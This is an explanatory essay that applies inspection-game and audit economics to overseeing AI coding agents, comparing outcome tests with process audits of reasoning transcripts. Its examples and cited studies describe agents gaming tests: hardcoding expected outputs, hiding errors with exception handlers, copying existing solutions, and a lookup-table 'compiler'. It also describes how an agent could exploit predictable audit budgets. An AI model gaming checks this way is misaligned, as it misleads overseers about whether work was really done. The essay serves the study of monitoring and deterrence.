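# Allocating oversight effort between checking reasoning and checking outcomes

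## The two kinds of check and a running example

Someone who hands work to an AI system and has to answer for the result can check the work in two ways, by testing what the system produced or by reviewing the reasoning and actions behind it. Testing usually takes little effort. Reviewing usually takes more, sometimes far more, but it can reveal problems that no test of the product would. Hardly anyone has time to do both on every task, so the overseer has to decide how much of each to do. Arms inspectors and tax authorities have faced much the same decision for decades, and game theorists and economists developed most of the relevant theory with people like them in mind.

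### What an overseer can look at

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to browse the web and to write and run code, and can work through a long task without a person approving each step. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, lists critical national infrastructure and financial services among the settings where agents may operate. Before it answers or acts, a current model typically writes out intermediate text, called its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, this text contains thinking that helps the model reach its final answer, so an overseer might learn something by reading it. The transcript consists of the chain of thought, the agent's actions (commands, file edits, web requests) and the results of those actions.

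An outcome check tests only the finished result. For code, that normally means running tests, preferably ones the agent has never seen; for a mathematics question, it means comparing the answer with a key. A process audit examines the agent's reasoning, its actions or both to see how it reached the result. People can do the audit, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that overseers now commonly use another language model. How much the auditor can learn depends on the system's monitorability, which AISI defines as the degree to which an overseer can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

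The two checks miss different things. Tests on a coding task check only the final code, so they can show that a change passes but not how the agent produced it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, ran an automated review of transcripts from one of its own models on bug-fixing tasks drawn from real software projects. In 4.32% of runs the model had retrieved material from an existing solution, and those runs passed the tests 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all runs. Hidden tests are little help here, because a copied fix that works will pass them too. Whether copying counts as a violation (the conduct the overseer wants to prevent) depends on the overseer's goal. A company that only needs the bug fixed may not mind, but a developer training the model will mind a good deal, because the training then rewards the model for finding answers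 online and doesn't make it better at debugging.

Process audits also miss some misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading chains of thought for signs of an intent to misbehave, but concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected. A reader can also produce a false positive by wrongly flagging honest work.

The volume of material is also a problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents now write more than any developer can review, so automated tests have to do all the checking. The Qwen Team likewise considers expert human review faithful and robust but impossible to scale. A language model that reads transcripts costs less than an expert, but it still has to read a long record, and someone has to investigate whatever it flags.

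### Catching, deterring and measuring

An overseer may check to catch and correct violations, to make them less likely, or to find out how often they happen. A single audit can serve all three purposes, but the best way to allocate a budget differs between them. Much confusion about whether audits "work" comes from failing to distinguish these purposes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons, met this problem early. *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection* quotes the agency's stated objective, which combines timely detection of a diversion with "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* adds the task of confirming that no diversion took place, and notes a worry that some aspects of safeguards had received too much weight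 at the expense of others. Such confirmation is close to measurement because the inspector wants a well-founded statement about the whole stock of material, including material that raised no suspicion.

Checking to catch bad work helps only on the tasks that are checked. It is worth the effort if it finds enough bad work, so the overseer does best to check where bad work seems likely. Checking to deter bad work also affects unchecked tasks, provided the agent cannot tell in advance which tasks will be checked. An audit programme that finds nothing may therefore be a complete success or useless, and its findings alone cannot show which. Whether a trained model responds to audits in this way is an empirical question, though *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which tested random audits during training, attributes most of their effect to deterrence.

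An overseer needs a random sample to measure how often violations occur. Suppose the overseer draws 200 tasks at random and audits them with a check that catches 90% of violations and never flags honest work. If the check finds nine violations, the raw rate is 4.5%, and dividing by 0.9 gives an estimate of 5%. If the overseer had instead picked the 200 most suspicious tasks and found nine violations, they would learn very little about the rest. The correction also requires knowing what share of violations the check catches, so somebody has to test the check itself. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposes this kind of testing for AI monitors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and what kind.

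Outcome checks can also be used for measurement, as in *SpecBench*. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with one set of tests that the agent could see and another that it could not. The visible tests tried features one at a time, while the hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, a visible test might try one type of query, and a hidden test would join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups all at once. The study uses the difference between the two pass rates to measure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is meant to check. The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but among the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup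 table of test inputs.

That number is useful, but it doesn't separate gaming from incompetence. An agent that builds every feature honestly but fails to make them work together produces the same gap as one that games the tests. The study found larger gaps in weaker models, which fits incompetence at least as well as gaming. The code alone is enough to identify the lookup table as gaming, but in most other cases someone would have to read the transcript to tell the difference.

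### The running example

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report. It can find the cause and repair it, or it can take a shortcut that only looks like a fix. One shortcut is to wrap the failing code in a broad exception handler, which removes the error message but leaves the fault in place. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists this as a cheating signal. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes another shortcut, in which the agent opens the test file, finds the exact inputs and expected outputs, and writes code that returns those outputs instead of computing them.

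A quick test would catch some of these and miss others. Fresh inputs expose the memorized outputs, but the exception handler may well pass if the hidden test only checks that the program doesn't crash. A process audit is more likely to catch both, but it can also fail. The same paper on escalation channels describes a variant in which the agent copies its answer from a worked example in the task description and never opens a test file. An auditor who looked only for suspicious file access would miss it.

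The table gives hypothetical numbers for this situation. Their only purpose is to keep the arithmetic the same from one argument to the next.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | The agent's gain from a shortcut that goes uncaught | 1 |
| $F$ | The agent's penalty for a shortcut that the overseer catches | 4, later 1 |
| $H$ | Harm to the overseer from an uncaught shortcut | 200 |
| $c_O$, $d_O$ | Cost of an outcome check, and its chance of catching a shortcut | 1 and 30% |
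| $c_P$, $d_P$ | Cost of a process audit, and its chance of catching a shortcut | 20 and 90% |
| $a_O$, $a_P$ | Audit rates: the share of tasks on which the overseer runs each check | The overseer's choice |
| $q$ | Detection probability: the overall chance that the overseer catches a shortcut | Depends on the audit rates |
| $q^*$ | Deterrence threshold: the lowest $q$ at which a shortcut stops paying | 0.2 when $F = 4$, 0.5 when $F = 1$ |

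The first two rows are in the agent's units, and the harm and costs are in the overseer's, so adding a penalty to a cost makes no sense.

Auditing every task just to catch shortcuts can cost more than it saves, even when the audit is good and the harm is large. Suppose the harm is 200, a process audit costs 20, and one task in twenty ends in a shortcut. Without any checks, the overseer loses 10 per task on average. Auditing every task would reduce that loss by 9 but cost 20 per task. If audits also deter shortcuts, the overseer may be able to get most of the benefit by auditing only a fraction of tasks, and the threshold $q^*$ gives the fraction to aim for.

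Set the agent's payoff from an honest fix at zero. A shortcut brings $g$ with probability $1-q$ and costs $F$ with probability $q$, so it does not pay when

$$(1-q)\,g - qF \le 0,$$

$$\text{that is, when}\quad q \ge \frac{g}{g+F} = q^*.$$

With $F = 4$ the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. With $F = 1$ it is 1/2, or 0.5. A weaker penalty has to go with more frequent detection. (Strictly, at the threshold itself the agent is indifferent, and the overseer needs to be a shade above it.)

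This formula does not include the harm $H$, so a very damaging shortcut is no harder to deter than a trivial one with the same gain and penalty, although deterring it matters more. The threshold also does not depend on which kind of check catches the shortcut. If the overseer runs one kind of check at audit rate $a$, and that check catches a share $d$ of shortcuts in the tasks it audits, then $q = ad$. An outcome check on every task gives $q = 0.3$, and so does a process audit on every third task. Either one is above the threshold of 0.2 but below 0.5.

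An "incentive" in this calculation can be the agent's deliberate weighing of gains and penalties, or it can be a training signal that makes the behaviour more probable. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the second sense.

### Mixed equilibrium and commitment

The threshold assumes a fixed audit rate to which the agent responds, but the overseer can usually respond too. If the overseer never audits, the agent benefits from taking the shortcut. If the agent always takes the shortcut, auditing becomes worthwhile. Once the overseer audits everything, the agent gives up the shortcut. The audits then cost money and find nothing, so the overseer stops auditing, and no pair of fixed strategies is stable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), a mathematical study of inspectors who have fewer inspections than occasions to use them, gives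 this cycle as the intuitive reason why both players randomize.

The resting point is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side randomizes and neither gains by changing its own probabilities. Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. The overseer audits just often enough that the shortcut and the honest fix have the same expected payoff for the agent, which puts $q$ exactly at $q^*$. The agent takes the shortcut just often enough that the overseer does equally well whether or not it audits. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same result for a model and an automated auditor that train together. In their simplest version, where an audit always reaches the right verdict, the equilibrium audit rate equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the drop in reward when the auditor catches it. In the running example, the reward drops five units, from 1 to −4, so the rate is again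 one fifth.

In a mixed equilibrium some violations still happen, because otherwise the overseer would have no reason to keep auditing. The overseer can avoid these violations by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when auditing no longer looks worthwhile. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. The inspector announces a strategy and keeps to it, and the other side can only respond. The gain can be large. In von Stengel's model, the committed inspector follows the same random schedule as before, but the other side now obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. More generally, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that a player who can commit to a randomized strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both sides move at once.

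Announcing an audit rate is easier than keeping to it. When an overseer has deterred every shortcut, every audit comes back clean, and each one, taken alone, looks like a waste of the 20 it cost. Cutting the rate would save money this month and do no harm until the agent adjusted its behaviour. To stay committed, the overseer needs something that keeps the rate up despite the clean results, such as a random draw that sends a fixed share of tasks to audit regardless of what recent audits have found.

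## Inspection games, 1962 to 1990

Inspection games grew out of arms control, where a government might sign a treaty and then look for a chance to break it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Ikle (1960) considered violators whom the risk of detection alone would not deter. Such violators must also fear consequences that outweigh the gain, and Ikle discussed possible ones, from adverse world opinion to military measures by the injured country. In the running example, these consequences are the penalty $F$.

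*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), also written at RAND, dealt with the chance of detection when the inspector can make only a few inspections. Under a nuclear test ban, for instance, the inspector might face a long series of seismic events, any of which could be a hidden test, and have the right to examine a fixed number of them. Dresher assumed that the other side might adapt to escape inspection, so ordinary sampling theory, which assumes that the items sampled don't change in response to inspection, doesn't quite fit.

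### Two occasions, one inspection

The smallest version of the game has two occasions to cheat and one inspection. The violator gains 1 from an uncaught violation, loses 1 from a caught one and gets 0 for complying throughout. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse. An inspection always catches a violation on the same occasion, and the violator can see whether the inspector has used the inspection yet. The table shows the violator's expected payoff for each combination of choices on the first occasion.

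| | Violator waits | Violator cheats now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects now | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector holds back | 0 | +1 |

The top left entry is +1 because the inspector has used the only inspection, so the violator can safely cheat on the second occasion. If the inspector doesn't inspect and the violator doesn't cheat on the first occasion, the inspector will certainly inspect on the second, so the violator complies and gets 0.

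If the inspector inspects the first occasion with probability $p$, cheating at once is worth $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ to the violator, and waiting is worth $p$. The two are equal when $p = 1/3$, and the game is then worth 1/3 to the violator. By the same calculation for the inspector, the violator cheats on the first occasion with probability 1/3. When both play this way, the inspector catches a violation with probability 1/9, a violation goes uncaught with probability 4/9, and no violation occurs with probability 4/9.

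The inspector should hold back on the first occasion more often than not, because an unused inspection still protects the second. If the inspector tossed a fair coin to decide, the violator would wait and gain 1/2 on average.

The general game has $n$ occasions and $m$ inspections. Write $V(n,m)$ for its value to the violator. With no inspections left the violator cheats safely, so $V(n,0)=1$, and with an inspection for every occasion the violator complies, so $V(n,n)=0$. In between, the inspector again chooses $p$ to make cheating now and waiting equally attractive:

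$$1-2p = p\,V(n-1,m-1) + (1-p)\,V(n-1,m).$$

Solving for $p$ and substituting gives the recursion

$$V(n,m) = \frac{V(n-1,m-1)+V(n-1,m)}{2+V(n-1,m-1)-V(n-1,m)}.$$

Dresher also found a closed form, which von Stengel later recovered as a special case of a more general solution:

$$V(n,m) = \frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}}, \qquad p = \frac{1-V(n,m)}{2}.$$

For two occasions and one inspection, this is $1/(1+2)$, or 1/3, as before. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, uses a customs inspector and a smuggler and a different payoff scale, but its formula reduces to the same expression. The numbers for ten occasions are as follows.

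| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting the first occasion | Value to the violator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.04 |

The value falls quickly but reaches zero only when every occasion has its own inspection, since until then the violator can hope that the inspections run out first. The value also depends on the penalty. If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, von Stengel's formula gives 0.70 for three inspections instead of 0.48.

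Dresher's violator wants to cheat once, but a coding agent can take a shortcut on every task, and it usually goes on working after the overseer catches one. Ferguson and Melolidakis solved a version closer to this, in which the smuggler may act at every stage and incurs a penalty each time the inspector catches him. The inspector should then inspect with the same probability at every stage, the deterrence threshold $q^*$, until the inspections run out or there are enough for every remaining stage. With twenty stages, a single inspection and a threshold of one half, the inspector uses the inspection at the first stage half the time, because holding it back would let the smuggler act freely in the meantime.

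An inspector normally doesn't learn what happened on uninspected occasions. Von Stengel showed that this ignorance need not hurt the inspector. In a game that allows several violations but ends the first time the violator is caught, the best inspection schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

### The running example as a one-shot game

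Auditing a single bug report is simpler than Dresher's problem because the overseer has no reason to save audits for later. Suppose the overseer can run only process audits, the penalty is $F=4$, and any audit that catches a shortcut does so in time to prevent the harm. Each cell of the table gives the overseer's expected loss, followed by the agent's expected payoff.

| | Agent makes an honest fix | Agent takes the shortcut |
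|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | 20, 0 | 40, −3.5 |
| Overseer does not audit | 0, 0 | 200, 1 |

The 40 is the audit's cost of 20 plus an expected harm of 20, since the audit has a 10% chance of missing a shortcut that does 200 in harm. The agent's expected payoff is −3.5 because it has a 90% chance of being caught and losing 4, and a 10% chance of being missed and gaining 1.

If the agent takes the shortcut with probability $x$, an audited task costs the overseer $20 + 20x$ on average and an unaudited one costs $200x$. These are equal when

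$$x = \frac{c_P}{d_P H} = \frac{20}{0.9 \times 200} = 11.1\%.$$

The agent in turn is indifferent when the detection probability is 0.2. An audit catches 90% of shortcuts, so the audit rate must be $0.2/0.9$, or 22.2%. These two rates are the mixed equilibrium.

The overseer loses 22.2 per task, which matches the digits of the audit rate only by coincidence. Audits account for 4.4 and harm from undetected shortcuts for the other 17.8. In general, the loss is $c_P/d_P$, which does not depend on the harm $H$. If $H$ doubled, audits would be worthwhile at half the violation rate, so the agent would take shortcuts half as often.

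All this assumes that the overseer would want to audit a task if the agent were certain to take the shortcut, that is, $c_P < d_P H$. If the audit takes too much effort or the shortcut does too little harm for this to hold, an overseer who cannot commit never audits and the agent always cheats.

### Maschler's inspector leadership

Most of that loss is avoidable. In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler gave Dresher's game more realistic payoffs, in which a caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because inspection has failed to prevent cheating. He also let the inspector announce a randomized strategy and keep to it, publishing the odds and letting a "roulette wheel" decide, as von Stengel puts it. It is natural to give only the inspector this option, because a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will cheat a third of the time.

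Suppose that in the two-occasion game the inspector loses 1 if a violation goes uncaught and 1/2 if it is caught. Without commitment, the inspector still inspects on the first occasion with probability 1/3, but the violator now cheats on that occasion with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector instead announces the 1/3 probability and keeps to it, the violator complies as long as the inspection remains unused. The inspector then loses only when the inspection is used on the first occasion, leaving none for the second, so the expected loss falls to 1/3. The violator's expected payoff is the same in both cases.

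In the coding agent example, the overseer leads by committing to an audit rate just above 22.2%. The agent then does better by making an honest fix on every task. The harm of 17.8 disappears, leaving only the loss from audits, about 4.4 per task. Commitment reduces the loss from $c_P/d_P$ to $q^*c_P/d_P$, so with a threshold $q^*$ of 0.2, it cuts the loss to a fifth.

Dresher's and Maschler's inspectors have a fixed number of inspections, and the other side can count how many are left. This creates a weakness that doesn't appear in the one-shot game: in the leadership game, the violator complies only until the inspections run out. An overseer with a monthly audit budget has the same problem if the agent, or whoever operates it, can tell when the money is gone. Von Stengel mentions the alternative of writing an overall inspection frequency into the treaty and using a public randomizing device.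 Deciding at random whether to audit each task works similarly, and the agent can't wait for the last audit to pass because any later task might also be audited. The overseer's spending then varies from month to month, so it needs some reserve.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspectors who announce their procedures but whose checks can raise false alarms. They found that the other side still complies under reasonable assumptions. But if announcing the procedure has stopped all violations, every alarm is false. An overseer who penalizes the agent for each one narrows the gap between the payoffs of honest work and cheating, which raises the threshold.

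### A heavier penalty and the same violations

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that, contrary to common sense, harsher punishment does not reduce violations at equilibrium. His example was speeding. A driver deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how much speeding there is. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the second problem like the first, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he saw a footprint. He thought the economic theory of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work, rested on this mistake.

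His proof follows directly from the equilibrium formulas. In any mixed equilibrium, each side's strategy depends only on the other side's payoffs, so the violation rate depends only on the payoffs of the police. The penalty is one of the public's payoffs, so it can affect only how often the police enforce. In the running example, the violation rate $c_P/(d_P H)$ does not contain the penalty $F$. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 and halves the audit rate.

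| | $F=1$ | $F=4$ | $F=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence threshold $q^*$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Audit rate $a_P$ | 55.6% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Violation rate without commitment | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Overseer's loss per task without commitment | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Overseer's loss per task with commitment | 11.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

In Tsebelis's account, a heavier penalty makes drivers slow down at first, but the police then notice that there is less to catch and relax, and speeding returns to its old level. He found that rewards also do not reduce violations in the long run. If the overseer paid the agent 0.5 for each honest fix, the threshold would again fall to 0.1 and the audit rate to 11.1%, but the agent would still take shortcuts on one task in nine.

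Tsebelis thought that a superior who sets the rules inside an organization would still want heavier penalties, because they reduce the amount of monitoring needed. In the running example, raising the penalty from $F=4$ to $F=9$ saves 2.2 per task in audits, but the overseer loses the same amount to shortcuts that the extra audits would have caught. An overseer who cannot commit should therefore be indifferent to the size of the penalty.

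On this account, changing the monitor's own payoffs does reduce violations. If a process audit cost 10 instead of 20, the violation rate would fall from 11.1% to 5.6%, even though the agent's incentives would be the same.

Tsebelis defended the equilibrium against the objection that real people don't calculate like this. He argued that the same rates result when each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, and when both sides just move towards whatever has recently worked better. The second argument matters for trained models, which adapt in roughly this way, but it is weaker than he made it sound, because such players can circle the equilibrium without settling on it. The rates then hold at best as averages over a long period.

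His evidence was thin. He wrote that studies of crime had established an effect from how often the law is enforced but not from how severe the penalty is, and he quoted a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin that found no rigorous confirmation of a deterrent effect. An effect that researchers have failed to establish may still exist. A real effect is also hard to detect in such data because penalties and crime rates influence each other. Tsebelis himself suggested that legislators get stricter when crime rises.

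### Replies and the role of commitment

The argument drew replies the following year. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment*, William Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game. In the running example, suppose an overseer is holding the audit rate at 22.2% and facing no violations. Skipping one audit that is due saves 20. If the agent notices and both sides fall back to the mixed equilibrium, the overseer's loss rises from 4.4 to 22.2 per task, which more than offsets the saving within two tasks. An overseer with many tasks ahead may therefore keep to the rate out of self-interest, without any formal commitment. But if the agent never learns how often the overseer audits, a lapse has no such consequence, and the overseer is still tempted to cut the rate.

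The other part of the exchange concerned whether a two-player model is enough. Adding more drivers does not by itself restore the deterrent effect of penalties. As long as the police can shift their effort freely, total speeding must still settle at the level where the benefit of enforcement just matches the effort it takes, whatever the individual drivers are like.

The penalty paradox holds only when the overseer can audit more often than deterrence requires, and overseers of AI systems usually have limited capacity. Suppose the overseer can audit at most 15% of tasks. With $F=4$, that is too few to deter the agent, so it takes the shortcut every time. Raising the penalty to $F=9$ lowers the necessary audit rate to 11.1%, which is within the overseer's capacity, and the violation rate falls from 100% to 11.1%.

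In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) added two models, one in which both sides have incomplete information and one with many strategies, and again concluded that penalties change police behaviour but not the level of crime. His 1989 paper had already tried to extend the result to many strategies, using a theorem that any two-player game without an equilibrium in fixed strategies has exactly one mixed equilibrium. The theorem is false as stated. If one player in matching pennies has two identical ways to play heads, there is still no equilibrium in fixed strategies, but there are infinitely many mixed ones, because that player can divide the probability of heads between the two in any proportion. The error does not affect the original game, in which each side has two choices.

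Commitment undermines Tsebelis's conclusion more than any of these. He argued that the equilibrium stays the same when organized police choose an enforcement rate and a disorganized public merely reacts, because if the police exceeded the equilibrium rate, speeding would stop and they would then want to cut back. But police who are committed to a rate do not cut back, even if they want to. Von Stengel's treatment of leadership confirms that the inspection rate stays where Tsebelis put it, while violations drop to zero. As the last row of the table above shows, a heavier penalty then has no effect on the number of violations, but it halves the inspection needed to prevent them.

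An overseer who can commit will not necessarily use that power well. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) analysed a version of the game in which the inspector moves first and found that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase the number of infractions. Tsebelis's advice about the monitor's payoffs would suggest the opposite.

In the running example, a bonus for catching shortcuts can lead the auditor to prefer an agent that cheats. Suppose a separate team does the auditing, pays the 20 for each audit, and suffers a loss of 10, perhaps in blame, for each shortcut it misses. If the team can commit to an audit rate, it chooses to deter the agent, because its loss is 4.4 per task with deterrence and 10 if it never audits. If the team also receives a bonus of 50 for every shortcut it catches, it can reduce its loss to 2.4 by auditing just under 22.2% of tasks, which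 leaves the agent willing to take the shortcut every time. The team prefers this to deterrence, but the owner of the software, who bears the harm of 200, loses about 160 per task before paying any bonuses.

If the team could not commit to an audit rate in advance, the same bonus would have helped. Without the bonus, the team would gain too little from a catch to audit at all, so the agent would always cheat. With it, the violation rate falls to 37%. But when auditors can commit to a rate, the owner does better to pay them for carrying out the randomly selected audits, whatever they find, than to pay them per catch.

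## The economics of penalties and random audits, from 1968

In most inspection games, the penalty is fixed and the inspector chooses how often to inspect. In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*, Gary Becker (1968) let society choose both the penalty and the chance of detection, and looked for the combination that minimized total loss. That loss included the damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives what the offender pays, but prison is expensive for both the offender and the rest of society.

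### Rare audits with heavy penalties

If offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the expected penalty, then halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences the same and makes policing cheaper. Repeating this step lowers the cost of policing further. Becker concluded that the loss to society is therefore smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is correspondingly large. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than a frequent fine with the same expected value.

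In the running example, the quantity that trades off against detection is the whole drop from getting away with a shortcut to being caught, $g+F$. Raising $F$ from 4 to 99 increases this drop from 5 to 100 and so lowers the threshold $q^*$ from 0.2 to 0.01. An overseer who can commit then needs to audit only 1.1% of tasks instead of 22.2%, at a cost of 0.22 per task instead of 4.4. (Without commitment the overseer would simply relax, as in Tsebelis's speeding example.)

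Becker did not think that real societies should go this far. He cited studies of seven felonies in the United States, which found that offences responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment. On his theory, this pattern means that offenders on balance like risk, and that rare but heavy punishment is a poor deterrent for them. That inference depends on his theory, though, because offenders who pay little attention to unlikely punishments would produce the same pattern without liking risk.

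Rare audits also do little if the penalty doesn't deter the agent. At an audit rate of 1.1%, the agent takes 99 shortcuts on average before the overseer catches one, causing nearly 20,000 in harm at 200 each. An overseer who audits 22.2% of tasks still catches about one shortcut in five. So the policy that looks most efficient on paper relies most on the assumption that the agent responds to incentives.

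### Limits on the penalty

The most obvious limit on Becker's logic is the maximum penalty. In *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987), which studies how to extract payments from people who can hide their wealth, nobody can pay more than they own. If the overseer can impose a penalty of at most 4 on the coding agent, the audit rate cannot fall below 22.2%.

As noted earlier, penalizing false positives raises the threshold. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, made the same point about convicting innocent people. Let $\varphi$ be the share of honest work that a process audit wrongly flags. An honest agent now expects to lose $a_P\varphi F$ per task, and the audit rate needed for deterrence becomes

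$$a_P \ge \frac{g}{d_P(g+F)-\varphi F}.$$

With $\varphi$ at 5%, the required rate rises only slightly, from 22.2% to 23.3% when $F=4$ and from 1.11% to 1.18% when $F=99$. The honest agent's expected loss is similar under both penalties, at about 0.05 and 0.06 per task. But losses under the heavier penalty are rarer and larger, with an honest agent losing 99 on about one task in 1,700 rather than 4 on about one task in 86.

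A risk-neutral agent would hardly care about the difference, but a risk-averse one would. If the penalty falls on a contractor who supplies the agent, for example, a risk-averse contractor might demand more money or turn the work down. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for heavy penalties when audits never flag honest work and weakens it when audits sometimes do.

Stigler's other objection concerns marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a small offence rather than a large one. If a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. In the running example, suppose the agent can also take a larger shortcut that brings it 2 instead of 1 and does far more harm. Suppose too that the overseer can audit only every third task, which makes the detection probability 0.3, and that the penalty cannot exceed 4. The table gives the agent's expected payoffs.

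| Agent's choice | Penalty of 4 for either shortcut | Penalty of 1 for the small one, 4 for the large one |
|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 0 | 0 |
| Small shortcut, gain 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Large shortcut, gain 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If both shortcuts carry the maximum penalty, the agent takes the large one. If the overseer lowers the penalty for the small shortcut, the agent switches to it. An overseer who cannot deter both may prefer to tolerate the small one. If the budget allows, it is better to raise the detection probability above one third, which deters both at the full penalty.

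Stigler also complained about how enforcement agencies justify their budgets. In fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission reported inspecting 12,625 plants and settling 213 cases to keep fur and textile labels truthful. Such counts don't show whether half as many inspections would have been enough.

### Audits that depend on a report

So far the overseer has audited every task at the same rate. Often the agent reports something first, and the overseer can base the chance of an audit on that report. Economists call this problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and a business owner whose income only the owner can see. They agree in advance what the owner will pay and which reports will lead to an audit. An audit always reveals the true income.

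The owner must pay the same fixed sum for every income that the investor does not audit. Otherwise the owner would always claim whichever unaudited income required the smallest payment. When business is bad, the owner can pay less but has to submit to an audit. If audits cannot be random, then under the best contract the investor audits every report below a threshold and none above it. This looks a lot like ordinary debt, where the lender inspects the books only after a default.

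Townsend also showed that this contract wastes audits, and called the finding "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme". An owner who hid income and was sure to be audited would lose far more than they could gain by lying, so a somewhat smaller chance of an audit would still keep the owner honest.

An example with two possible income reports shows how much money random audits can save. Half of all taxpayers earn 100 and owe 40, and the other half earn 200 and owe 80. An audit costs 20 and always finds the truth, and the tax authority can take everything from a liar. Taxpayers are risk neutral. Nobody gains by overstating their income, so the authority needs to audit only reports of 100.

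A high earner keeps 120 after an honest report. After a false one, the same person keeps 160 if there is no audit and nothing if there is. With an audit probability of $p$, honesty is at least as good when

$$120 \ge (1-p)\times 160,$$

$$\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 25\%.$$

The authority can do better by charging 50 to everyone who reports a low income and refunding it all if an audit confirms the report. If it audits 20% of low reports, honest low earners still pay 40 on average. But a high earner who lies and escapes an audit now keeps 150 instead of 160, so that audit rate is enough to make lying unprofitable.

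| Treatment of low reports | Audit rate | Tax if not audited | Tax if audited and truthful | Audit cost per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every one | 100% | – | 40 | 10 |
| Audit at random | 25% | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Audit at random, with a refund | 20% | 50 | 0 | 2 |
| Audit rarely, with a huge prize | 1% | 80 | −3,920 | 0.1 |

The last row reverses Becker's argument, with an enormous reward for honesty in place of an enormous punishment. Border and Sobel found that without a limit on rewards, the principal (their term for the party collecting the money) can keep improving the scheme by raising the reward and auditing less often. They ruled out unlimited rewards because at some point nobody would believe that the principal would pay.

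With that limit in place, they proved that efficient schemes for risk-neutral agents share the features of the refund scheme. The chance of an audit falls as reported wealth rises, people who report the highest wealth are never audited, and an honest person is at least as well off after an audit as without one. In their example, half the population has wealth of 1, a quarter has 2 and a quarter has 3, and an audit costs 1. The best scheme audits three fifths of the lowest reports and one fifth of the middle ones. It brings in 1.1 per person after audit costs, while the best scheme without randomness brings in 1.0.

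Risk aversion changes some of these results. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, credits Mookherjee and Png (1989) with showing that random audits can also be best when the audited party is risk averse. Border and Sobel say that an audit should still leave such people no worse off if they reported honestly. However, varying their payments between a large charge and a full refund exposes them to risk they dislike, so the best schemes generally don't use such extreme refunds. A huge prize also appeals less to people when each extra unit of money matters less to them. When Border and Sobel wrote, it was still unknown whether audit rates always fall with reported income in this case.

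All these schemes require a stronger commitment than Maschler's inspector had to make. The tax authority must pay 20 for an audit that it expects to confirm an honest report, and then hand back 50. Border and Sobel's title refers to the film in which brigands demand tribute from a village. Once the brigands have paid for a search, they would rather take everything than keep their promise. If the villagers expect that, the best available scheme no longer needs randomness. Border and Sobel suggested that the brigands might swear an oath by a vindictive god, or set up a bureaucracy whose officials have no reason to break the promise.

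Ahmadzadeh reaches a similar result for a regulator that sets pollution limits and rewards an honest firm with a looser limit after inspection. A regulator that can commit to both its limits and its inspections should inspect some firms at random. If it can commit to only one of the two, it does at least as well by always inspecting certain reports and never inspecting the others.

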